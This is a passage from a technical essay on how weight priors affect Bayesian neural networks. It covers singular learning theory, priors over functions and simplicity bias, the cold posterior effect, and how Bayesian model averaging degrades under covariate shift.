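Non-identifiable parameters can still be meaningful, though. A mixture of two bell curves for adult heights is non-identifiable, because swapping the labels of the two components leaves the distribution unchanged. Both means are still heights in centimetres, and most people could say that they probably lie between 150 and 190. Conversely, the coefficient of x⁷ in a tenth-degree polynomial is identifiable, but hardly anyone has a view about it. To have a view about a parameter, someone needs to be able to describe its effect without knowing the other parameters, and this is rarely possible in a network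 with many layers.

A designer might try to restore the prior's meaning by choosing a model without layers, but according to Watanabe, layers are what let a network approximate arbitrary functions efficiently. The designer could instead treat all parameters that give the same distribution as a single point. The map from points to distributions is then one-to-one, but Watanabe notes that the neighbourhood of a singular point is generally infinite-dimensional.

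In the network f(x) = a·tanh(bx), all parameters with a = 0 or b = 0 give the zero function, so they become a single point when we treat parameters that give the same function as one. Moving away from a = 0 at a fixed b changes the function in the direction tanh(bx), and these directions are linearly independent for different positive values of b. Infinitely many independent directions therefore start from that single point, and no finite set of coordinates can describe them all.

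### Stating a belief about functions instead

A prior can be defined directly over functions, even when the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. A Gaussian process is one such prior, and its covariance can express a belief about how smooth the function is. A designer could therefore state a belief about functions and look for a weight prior that matches it.

For the regression y = abx, this takes one line. Suppose someone considers all slopes t = ab between −1 and 1 equally likely. Under uniform priors on a and b, the slope's density of ½ log(1/|t|) is too high near zero. Dividing by the excess gives the weight prior

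φ(a, b) = 1/(4 log(1/|ab|)),

under which the slope is exactly uniform. This density falls to zero on the cross, so it is not an ordinary prior. It changes the multiplicity m from 2 to 1, and the free energy then grows like ½ log n, as in a regular model with the slope as its only parameter. A belief that sounds neutral about functions thus requires an unusual prior on the weights.

Fixing b at 1 and drawing a from a uniform distribution gives the same distribution over slopes as that prior. A belief about functions determines the total probability of each set of equivalent weights, but not how to divide that probability within the set.

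Watanabe's second step is therefore wrong if read as a claim of impossibility, but it still describes practice fairly. The calculation for y = abx relied on knowing every pair of weights that gives each slope, and nobody knows the equivalent for a large network. Some researchers avoid translating from weights to functions by putting the prior on functions directly, sometimes to constrain behaviour.

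### Judging a prior by its predictions

Watanabe's alternative is to choose a family of priors, such as normal (ridge) or Laplace (lasso) priors, and tune its hyperparameter. Tuning by free energy and tuning by cross-validation can give different values. He notes that the model and prior pair with the lowest free energy generally differs from the pair with the lowest generalisation error, and that the best pair depends on the sample size.

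The disagreement arises because the free energy F_n adds up the losses on all n predictions, including the early ones, while cross-validation estimates only the loss on the next prediction. If a prior gives only a billionth of its probability to the region that predicts best, it may add as much as 20.7 nats to F_n. Once there are enough data to outweigh the prior, it barely affects the next prediction, but F_n still includes the loss it added earlier.

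Both criteria use only data from the same source as the training data. They can show that a prior improves prediction on data from that source, but not that it matches what the designer wants on other inputs. To judge whether it does, the designer needs to know which functions the prior favours.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes. A prior over weights therefore gives a prior over functions, in which the probability P(f) of a function f is the total prior probability of all weight settings that compute it.

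A perceptron with two inputs and no bias term is small enough to work out in full. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two weights have independent standard normal priors.

| Function | Weights that compute it | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | Both positive | 1/4 |
| x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
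| x₁ and not x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

The output for (0, 0) is always 0, which leaves eight conceivable functions. Two of them, "x₁ and x₂" and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", have probability zero under every prior on these weights, because the architecture cannot compute them. The other six are not equally likely.

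The number of input patterns with output 1 can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each count has probability 1/4. The 2023 preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cites a proof that the counts are equally likely for any number of inputs under weak assumptions. With seven inputs there are 128 input patterns, and the constant function has probability 1/128. All the functions that output 1 on exactly 64 patterns together have probability 1/128. A plain prior on the weights therefore strongly favours the constant function over a typical balanced one.

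Changing the width of the normal prior has no effect on this table, because only the signs and relative sizes of the weights matter. Moving the centre of both priors from 0 to 1.28 raises the probability of "x₁ or x₂" from 25 to 81 per cent. We need the parameter-function map, as well as the formula for the prior, to see that only the centre affects behaviour here.

The prior over functions also determines predictions for inputs the learner has not seen. Suppose the only training example is that (1, 1) gives 1. Three functions in the table fit this example. "x₁ or x₂" has posterior probability 1/2, while "x₁" and "x₂" have 1/4 each. The probability that (0, 1) gives 1 is therefore 3/4. With a uniform prior over all conceivable functions, it would be 1/2, however many other inputs the learner had seen.

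In a network whose output is 1 when a final weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, a normal prior centred on zero makes a function and its opposite equally probable. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and bias swaps all the 0s and 1s, and because the prior is symmetric about zero, it gives both settings the same density. For example, before training, a network that flags only dangerous requests is as probable as one that flags every request except the dangerous ones.

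### How initialisation scale changes the prior over functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the prior over functions in larger networks and then changed it. Their main test case has seven binary inputs, so a function is a string of 128 bits and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, the kind used in file compression, can shorten its string.

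The networks had 10 layers, 40 units per hidden layer and tanh activations. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from normal distributions, 100 million times for each width σ_w from 1 to 8. The probability of a function falls roughly like 2^(−K) at σ_w = 1, and more slowly at σ_w = 8.

Apart from the biases, multiplying all the weights by 8 has the same effect as replacing tanh(z) with tanh(8z), which is close to a step function. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, and physicists call this regime chaotic. The preprint shows that if width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent and all functions are equally likely. With small weights and large biases, all inputs end up with the same output.

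In ReLU networks, changing σ_w barely alters the prior over functions. Without biases, multiplying all the weights by 8 multiplies the output by a positive number, so its sign doesn't change, as in the perceptron. The effect of changing σ_w therefore depends on the activation function, which supports Watanabe's view that the prior is part of the model.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the tanh networks from 1,000 random initialisations on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, and the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned one more complex than the target. For very complex targets, both did badly.

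In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, all the solutions from the σ_w = 1 networks had complexity below about 70, while all those from the σ_w = 8 networks were above it.

Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are, by the paper's estimate, about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1, this total is the same for all K. At α = 0.9, it grows about 1,000-fold for every 100 bits of added complexity. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can thus mean that the network almost always computes a complex one.

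### Why the effect is so large

These results are consistent with the theorem that an ordinary prior contributes only a constant. Both normal priors have a fixed width, and examples of all 128 inputs would identify the function under either prior. But the experiment stops at 64 examples, when 2⁶⁴ functions still fit perfectly. These functions have equal likelihoods, so the posterior odds between any two of them equal the prior odds.

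They also show that the prior density on the weights is a poor guide to the size of that constant. The network has more than 10,000 weights, so reducing σ_w from 8 to 1 raises the log density at the origin by more than 20,000 nats. But under a uniform prior over functions, 64 noise-free labels have a free energy of only 64 log 2, or 44 nats. No prior can reduce the free energy below zero, so even the best prior over functions improves on the uniform one by at most 44 nats.

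Those 44 nats are still enough to separate good predictions from guesses. Mingard and colleagues use an approximate bound from learning theory: the error rate on new inputs is at most about the free energy divided by the number of examples. For the uniform prior, the bound is 0.69, which is useless because guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. If a better prior reduces the free energy to 6.4 nats, the bound falls to 0.1. A billion-to-one preference contributes 20.7 nats. That barely moved the critical sample size in an earlier example with 671,000 data points, but it is nearly half of the 44 nats here.

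Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so the optimiser could in principle explain the difference. To test this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from Bayes' rule alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1 per cent for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied the average by the measured prior probability of that complexity. The predictions reproduced the main trends for both widths, three targets and several training-set sizes. The prior is therefore the most likely explanation in the small system, although the method uses approximations and matches distributions of complexity rather than individual functions.

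Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger σ_w and greater depth again made generalisation worse. When they replaced 25 or 50 per cent of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler prior shrank. They could not calculate the likelihoods for these networks, so the Bayesian explanation here rests on the similarity between these results and those from the small system.

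The experiments are good evidence that a prior can strongly affect a network's behaviour, but mostly by weakening its preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference with a setting they call artefactual, and could not strengthen it significantly. The preference helps only if the target function is simple. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, every learner is right half the time on unseen inputs. The preprint reports that networks can do worse than chance on the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

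### Program length and degeneracy

The 2^(−K) pattern resembles a result about computer programs. Suppose a machine reads 100-bit codes and shows a certain behaviour whenever 60 of the bits have particular values, whatever the other 40 are. Then 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ codes produce the behaviour, so a uniform prior over codes gives it a probability of 2^(−60), the same as for a 60-bit program. Behaviours with shorter descriptions leave more bits unused, so more codes produce them and a uniform prior favours them.

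The learning coefficient λ measures the same thing for continuous parameters. The prior probability of a loss below 1/n is about n^(−λ), so specifying such a parameter takes about λ log₂ n bits. With a million examples, a regular model with two weights needs about 20 bits. For the cross under a uniform prior, the earlier calculation gave only 4.66 nats, or 6.7 bits, because one weight hardly matters once the other is close enough to zero.

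*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) makes this resemblance precise in a theorem about the Solomonoff distribution. That distribution assigns a data string z the probability M(z) that a universal computer fed random bits prints output beginning with z. Each program of ℓ bits that prints such output contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(z), so strings with many short programs are the most probable.

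For any computable Bayesian model, Troiani and Murfet construct a program that imitates it. The program starts with the whole parameter space and uses random bits to choose smaller and smaller cells, each with its prior probability. Before printing the t-th data point, it refines the cell until the log-probabilities at the centre are within 1/t² of those anywhere else in the cell. It then draws the data point from the model at the centre. The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats. The probability that the program prints a given dataset is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the marginal likelihood Z_n, at every sample size.

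The universal computer might run this program, so M(data) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the program's own probability for the data, where ℓ is the program's length. Under Watanabe's conditions, −log M(data) is therefore at most his formula for the free energy, including the λ log n term, plus a constant independent of n.

The prior affects the constant part of this bound in two ways. Its density affects Z_n by a bounded amount, as before. The program also has to include instructions for computing the prior probability of each cell, and the length of these instructions adds to the bound. A prior that takes 1,000 more bits to describe raises the bound by 693 nats at every sample size. Degeneracy lowers λ, which reduces the bound by more as n grows.

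Using the Solomonoff distribution still requires choosing a prior, because its values depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes −log M by at most a constant, determined by the length of the programs that let each computer simulate the other. If such a program is 10,000 bits long, the constant can be as large as 6,900 nats, which is more than the effect of a difference of 5 in λ at any realistic sample size.

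The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the data may have a much shorter program that has nothing to do with the model. The bound also holds for models that predict badly, but the formula's first term, nL_n(w₀), is then large. The theorem does not imply that an actual neural network's prior over functions resembles M. In their preprint, Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the connection between their findings and Solomonoff's theory is superficial or profound.

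Program length and probability over functions also leave out how a program works. Two of Murfet and Troiani's noisy Turing machines can have identical outputs but different values of λ, depending on which entries in their code change the output when misread. If every entry affects the output independently, the loss is quadratic in all directions, as in a regular model. If a machine corrects its own errors, isolated misreadings have no effect. Many of the lowest-order terms of the loss then vanish, which puts an upper limit on λ. The posterior can therefore favour an error-correcting machine over a fragile one that gives the same answers, even though a belief about functions alone gives no reason to prefer either.

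## What do experiments on Bayesian neural networks show?

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior over weights. Researchers can therefore test a prior by sampling networks from the resulting posterior and scoring their averaged predictions on held-out data. A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method does this sampling by moving through weight space at random. Given enough time, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Sampling is the hard part of the test because, for a large network, nobody can prove that a run was long enough.

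Many of these experiments also vary a temperature T by raising the posterior to the power 1/T and rescaling it. T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior, and any lower value gives a cold posterior. At T = 0.01, each training example counts 100 times, and a standard normal prior on the weights becomes a normal prior with variance 0.01. If the data came from the model and the prior, T = 1 would give the best predictions on average. If a lower temperature does better, the cause may be the prior, the likelihood or the sampler.

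### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested two networks with standard normal priors on all weights. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM on 20,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset to predict whether a review was positive. Their sampler computed gradients on small batches of data, which takes much less computation than using the full dataset but is only approximately correct.

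At a temperature of T = 1, both Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they were still better than at T = 1. On IMDB, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

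To check the sampler, they generated data from the prior and the model, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. On small networks with ten units per layer, their sampler and a more exact one both performed best at T = 1. This made the sampler an unlikely cause, so they suspected the prior instead.

Wenzel et al. (2020) drew random weights for ResNet-20 from the prior and found that a typical draw put almost all the training photographs into the same few classes. Few people would hold that belief about photographs. They then varied the variance of the prior between 0.001 and 10, and a cold posterior did better than the ordinary Bayes posterior at every value they tried. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units. They concluded that the prior was probably part of the problem, though perhaps not all of it, and that rescaling it would not fix the problem.

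### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs far more computation (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior density. It uses gradients from the whole dataset and corrects the errors of the simulation with an accept-or-reject step. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. The whole run used 512 specialised chips and needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

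The network was a version of ResNet-20, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. At T = 1, predictions averaged over the posterior were 89.6 per cent accurate, compared with 83.4 per cent for a single network trained by gradient descent and 88.5 per cent for an ensemble of 50 such networks. On IMDB, T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature tested. The Bayes posterior worked well on held-out data from the same source, but did worse than the ensemble on corrupted photographs.

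Izmailov and colleagues then varied the prior. With normal priors, a very small variance hurt performance, but a wide range of larger variances gave similar results, all better than gradient descent. On IMDB they also compared three families of priors:

| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log likelihood per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1/40 | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
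| Mixture of two normals, variances 1/40 and 1/160 | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The logistic prior, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal, did best on all three measures, but the differences are small. With 25,000 reviews in the test set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each row also comes from a single chain of 80 samples, without repeats to measure how much the results vary due to the sampler's randomness.

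Izmailov and colleagues suggest why the width of the prior mattered so little. Large weights make a classifier's predictions very confident, and beyond some width nearly every sampled network assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1, so widening the prior further changes little. The networks' averaged predictions can remain well calibrated because their individual predictions differ on difficult images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the weight prior in determining the prior over functions.

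### Heavy tails and correlated weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by training networks with gradient descent, without any prior, and studying the resulting weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights in a filter were correlated.

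The researchers turned both observations into priors. For heavy tails, they used Laplace and Student-t distributions. At five standard deviations from zero, the log density of a normal prior is 12.5 nats below its peak, compared with 7.1 nats for a Laplace prior with the same variance. For convolutional filters, they used a normal prior whose correlations decay with distance. The correlation is 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter.

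The results depended on the architecture. In a three-layer fully connected network, heavy-tailed priors gave lower error than the normal prior at T = 1 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed. Calibration got worse on the digits and better on the clothing. In small convolutional networks, all the priors performed very similarly at T = 1, and the normal priors were slightly better in most comparisons. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior gave the best predictions but made the cold posterior effect stronger, because it helped most at low temperatures.

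Fortuin and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that the shape of the prior matters for fully connected networks. They ran five chains for each setting, and the chains for the small networks agreed closely. They also found the same ranking when they raised or lowered the prior variance by a factor of four.

Their regression experiments are harder to interpret. On nine standard datasets, no prior was best overall, and Fortuin and colleagues judged the choice of prior to matter little. But on one dataset, of power-plant measurements, the median squared error was 0.29 with a normal prior and 0.15 with a Student-t prior. The chains had also not mixed. R-hat, a common diagnostic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1, but it ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. The similarities and differences in scores are therefore weak evidence about the posteriors.

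### Prior, augmentation or labels?

The studies of 2020 and 2021 reached different conclusions about whether Bayesian networks need a cold posterior. Data augmentation explains much of the disagreement. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the images during training on CIFAR-10, as most practitioners do. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code without this step, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Fortuin and colleagues also found that it almost vanished without augmentation.

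Augmented images carry some extra information, so counting each photograph more than once is partly reasonable. One earlier paper used T = 1/5 for roughly this reason. But a flipped photograph is not an independent observation, and nobody has a rule for how much it should count. Statisticians could instead put the extra information into the prior by restricting it to functions that give a photograph and its mirror image the same label. If the information belongs in the prior, a poor prior would explain the augmentation result too.

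Wenzel and colleagues also found a cold posterior effect on IMDB, where they did not use augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain that result. Izmailov and colleagues found no such effect on IMDB with the same architecture. They used a better sampler, but they also used a much narrower prior, with variance 1/40 instead of 1. Cooling a standard normal prior to T = 1/40 gives it that same variance, and this temperature is within the range that worked best in Wenzel and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Part of the benefit of cooling may therefore have come from narrowing the prior. We cannot tell from these two studies, because both the sampler and the prior differed between them.

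Laurence Aitchison proposed a different explanation in 2020, that benchmark datasets contain too few ambiguous images. Suppose that ten people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which all ten agree. An image that people call a cat half the time and a dog the other half then has a 0.2 per cent chance of being included. If the network assigns probability p to the correct label, the probability that all ten people choose it is p¹⁰. Counting each example once in the likelihood therefore understates the evidence, and the appropriate temperature for the likelihood is about 1/10.

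In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations separately. They used ResNet-20 with standard normal priors and the 2020 sampler, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Without augmentation, T = 1 was close to the best temperature on both datasets, even though people had curated both. With augmentation, the cold posterior effect returned. Noci and colleagues then simulated curation by using a trained network as the labeller and keeping only images with unanimous labels. This also produced the effect, but only when they curated the test images as well as the training images.

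They tested the prior by training without augmentation on progressively smaller random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096. On these subsets, a cold posterior predicted better than the Bayes posterior, and its advantage grew as the subsets shrank. A bad prior should do more harm when there are fewer examples to outweigh it, whereas the best temperature should not depend on the size of the subset if curation is responsible.

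Noci and colleagues concluded that the data do not dominate the prior in large networks, because these networks have about as many weights as examples, or more. This is compatible with the theorem about constant terms, since the constant can be large in a network with many weights. But the experiment does not prove that the prior is at fault, since the impact of errors in the likelihood can also vary with sample size. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) likewise says that the conditions that produce the cold posterior effect are hard to pinpoint.

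### Can a confident prior replace a cold posterior?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a more general diagnosis in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proving that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the Bayes posterior underfits. A short calculation makes this plausible. If the likelihood is raised to the power 1/T and the prior is left unchanged, increasing 1/T lowers the posterior mean of the total training loss, at a rate equal to that loss's variance under the posterior. If slight cooling also lowers the test loss, the cooled posterior does better on both training and test data, so the Bayes posterior was underfitting.

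A model can underfit because it expects noisier labels than the data contain. According to Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Marek and colleagues give this as one explanation for the cold posterior effect. Their paper, *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), is about correcting the problem through the prior instead of the temperature.

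A model with a single unknown probability shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that an image's label is "cat", with a uniform prior. After one "cat" label, the predicted probability that the next label is "cat" is 2/3. If the likelihood has temperature 0.1, so that the label counts ten times, the prediction is 11/12, or about 0.92. The ordinary likelihood also gives 11/12 if the prior is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(−0.9), which puts most of its probability near 0 and 1. The two methods give the same prediction for any set of labels, although their posteriors for p have different widths.

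This small model makes the same predictions whether we attribute the problem to the likelihood or to the prior. The choice between a uniform and a confident prior matters most when a prediction depends on few labels. After 100 matching labels, the predicted probability of that label is 0.990 under the uniform prior and 0.999 under the confident one.

A network is harder to correct in this way because its prior is a distribution over weights. A wider normal prior can make typical predictions more confident, but it also changes which functions are probable. A narrower one pulls the weights towards zero and may worsen the underfitting. Rosa and colleagues distinguish how informative a prior is from how much confidence the researcher has in it. A more informative prior concentrates the posterior closer to the prior, while lower confidence concentrates it around solutions that fit the data. Their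 method can assign a different confidence to each block of parameters, whereas a cold likelihood treats all blocks alike.

### Sparse priors

Arnstad and colleagues build on the horseshoe prior. Their Dirichlet scale mixture prior divides a shared variance among the weights entering each hidden unit, drawing the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration α. For a unit with 100 incoming weights and α = 0.1, the division is typically about as uneven as an equal split among 10 weights with nothing for the other 90. With α = 1, it is typically about as uneven as an equal split among 50 weights. As α grows, the shares approach equality and the prior approaches a version of the horseshoe.

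The size of the budget is random, with one scale for the layer and one for each unit, so the prior can shrink an entire unit as well as single weights within it. In experiments on simulated and real data, Arnstad and colleagues report that the networks used substantially fewer effective parameters than networks with standard sparse priors, and lost less performance when the researchers removed weights. Predictive performance was competitive, and the benefits were clearest with correlated inputs and moderately small datasets.

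This prior clearly affects which weights the network uses, but the reported gains are more in sparsity and robustness than in accuracy. Similar accuracies alone are not enough to conclude that the prior had no influence on the posterior.

In a prior-data fitted network, the prior has a much more direct effect. Researchers choose a prior over prediction tasks, generate many artificial datasets from it and train a transformer to make approximately Bayesian predictions on new datasets. Coulson and Wells point to TabPFN, a network of this kind with state-of-the-art results on small tables of data. They think that whether such a predictor is statistically sound depends mainly on the prior. But this prior is over tasks and generates all the training data, so TabPFN's success is not evidence about priors on weights.

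### What similar accuracy can and cannot prove

Izmailov and colleagues found that the width of the prior barely affected accuracy, which is what one would expect if an ordinary prior had little effect on predictions. When setting up their sampler, they also assumed that the prior largely determines the scale of the posterior weights in a large network, and their measurements supported this. The width of the prior can therefore strongly affect the weights even when it barely affects accuracy.

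The priors they compared may also be too similar to reveal much. In most layers of their ResNet, a normalisation step divides the output of a convolution by its root mean square. Doubling all the weights and biases of that convolution then has almost no effect on what the network computes, so widening the prior on them barely changes the prior over functions. The width still matters for the last layer and the normalisation step's own parameters, but the architecture partly explains the flat curve on CIFAR-10. The variance experiment of Wenzel and colleagues has a similar limitation, since their ResNet also normalised its layers.

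The text network has no such normalisation, so its results are more informative about width, but the three families in the table have equal or similar variances. For a million independent draws from the logistic prior, the log-likelihood would on average be about 14,000 nats higher under that prior than under the normal prior, so the two are easy to tell apart from the weights. Yet the accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. This is direct evidence that a large difference in weight density need not have a large effect on predictions. A prior with a very different distribution over functions might still do harm, as the earlier experiments on initialisation scale in tanh networks suggest.

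Poor sampling could also explain similar scores, since a chain that stays near its starting point could give nearly the same accuracy under many priors. Izmailov and colleagues found that chains agreed well for most predictions, with R-hat below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. But R-hat was very large for some individual weights, and their comparisons of prior widths used only 40 samples from one chain.

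One study measured how well samplers that need less compute reproduce the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10. The first row of the table shows the agreement between one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain and the average of two others.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| Small-batch sampler with a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% |
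| The same with preconditioning, as in the 2020 study | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The cyclical sampler matches the accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but labels about 7 per cent of the images differently. Adding preconditioning, which rescales the steps in each layer, changed accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, several times the largest difference between prior families on IMDB. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that small differences in accuracy between priors mean little when the sampler is approximate.

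The studies that varied the family of priors used a fixed sample size for each dataset, so they do not test the claim about growth with n. A better test would be to compare two priors that imply clearly different functions, verify the sampler on both, and repeat the comparison with more and more data. If the conditions of singular learning theory hold and both priors are ordinary, the difference in average test loss should eventually shrink faster than 1/n. Noci and colleagues came closest to this design with their subsets of SVHN, but they varied the temperature and kept the prior the same.

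## What does the prior decide where the training data are silent?

Most of the experiments so far tested predictions on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Moving the weights in some directions doesn't change those predictions or the likelihood of any training example, so no amount of data from that source can correct the prior along those directions. They may still affect predictions on other inputs.

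### A pixel that is always black

In many collections of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. Let w be the weight from one of these pixels to a hidden unit. The pixel contributes w × 0 to the unit, so the likelihood does not depend on w. If the prior makes w independent of the other weights, the posterior for w is the same as its prior, after ten images or ten billion. (This fails under a horseshoe prior, whose shared scale lets data about the other weights affect w.)

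Now suppose the pixel has brightness p in a test image. Take a ReLU unit that receives 1 from the rest of the image, and give the pixel's weight w a standard normal prior. The unit outputs 1 + pw if that is positive and zero otherwise. At p = 0 the output is always 1. At p = 3 its average over the posterior is 1.76, and the unit outputs zero in 37 per cent of posterior samples. At p = 10 the average is 4.5. The average rises because ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so they cannot offset the positive ones. In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average and only the uncertainty would grow.

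Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, where the posterior density is highest. For w, this is the peak of the prior. A normal prior centred on zero gives w = 0, so the pixel has no effect on the trained network's output. This robustness also comes from the prior, since a prior centred on 1 would give w = 1.

The problem also arises when no pixel is constant. Suppose two pixels are equally bright in every training image. The data can determine the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, but not the difference, w₁ − w₂. If the weights have independent normal priors of equal width, the posterior distribution of the difference is the same as its prior, and the difference affects the output whenever the two pixels differ in a new image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves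 this for any fixed linear relation among the training inputs. In a convolutional network, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the filters cover.

The posterior for a weight also stays close to the prior when the weight's input varies only slightly. Suppose a linear regression has noise variance 1, a prior variance of 0.01 on one weight, and an input for that weight with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 60,000 examples, the weight's posterior variance is only about 6 per cent below the prior variance. It takes a million examples to halve the variance.

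### Tests on corrupted images

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the correct label for each input stays the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test its effects. For MNIST digits, they averaged 90 posterior samples from a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The table compares this average with a single network trained by gradient descent and with mean-field variational inference, which takes less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and approximates the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

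| Test images | Single network | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The methods are almost equally accurate on clean digits, but the first two differ by 27 percentage points on noisy ones. Mean-field inference is the crudest approximation to the posterior, yet it does better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on every corruption here. In the example with two equal pixels, mean-field inference can match the narrow posterior for w₁ + w₂ only by making both weights nearly certain, which also removes most of the variation in w₁ − w₂.

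The gap was similar for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs. At the strongest level of pixelation, the Bayesian average was 44 per cent accurate and the single network 69 per cent, although the Bayesian average had done better on clean photographs. A small convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested on photographed house numbers did nearly 20 points worse with Bayesian averaging than with ordinary training. The two methods performed about equally on that test for the fully connected network.

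Izmailov and colleagues checked their explanation by looking at the first layer's weights along the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with almost no variation, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the single network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 components with the least variation made the Bayesian average's predictions worse but barely affected the single network's. Noise along the 50 components with the most variation affected both about equally.

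Very small training sets leave more directions unconstrained, and the same gap then appears on clean digits. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network was 53.4 per cent accurate and the single network 66.4 per cent. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90 per cent.

Most of these experiments used small networks, but the checks on individual directions make the explanation convincing for noise. The posterior is in a sense correct, because under an independent normal prior a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one, and the training images contain no evidence against this.

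### Matching the prior to the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and other priors at several widths, and none matched the single network on all corruptions. Cold posteriors helped against noise but did little against most other corruptions.

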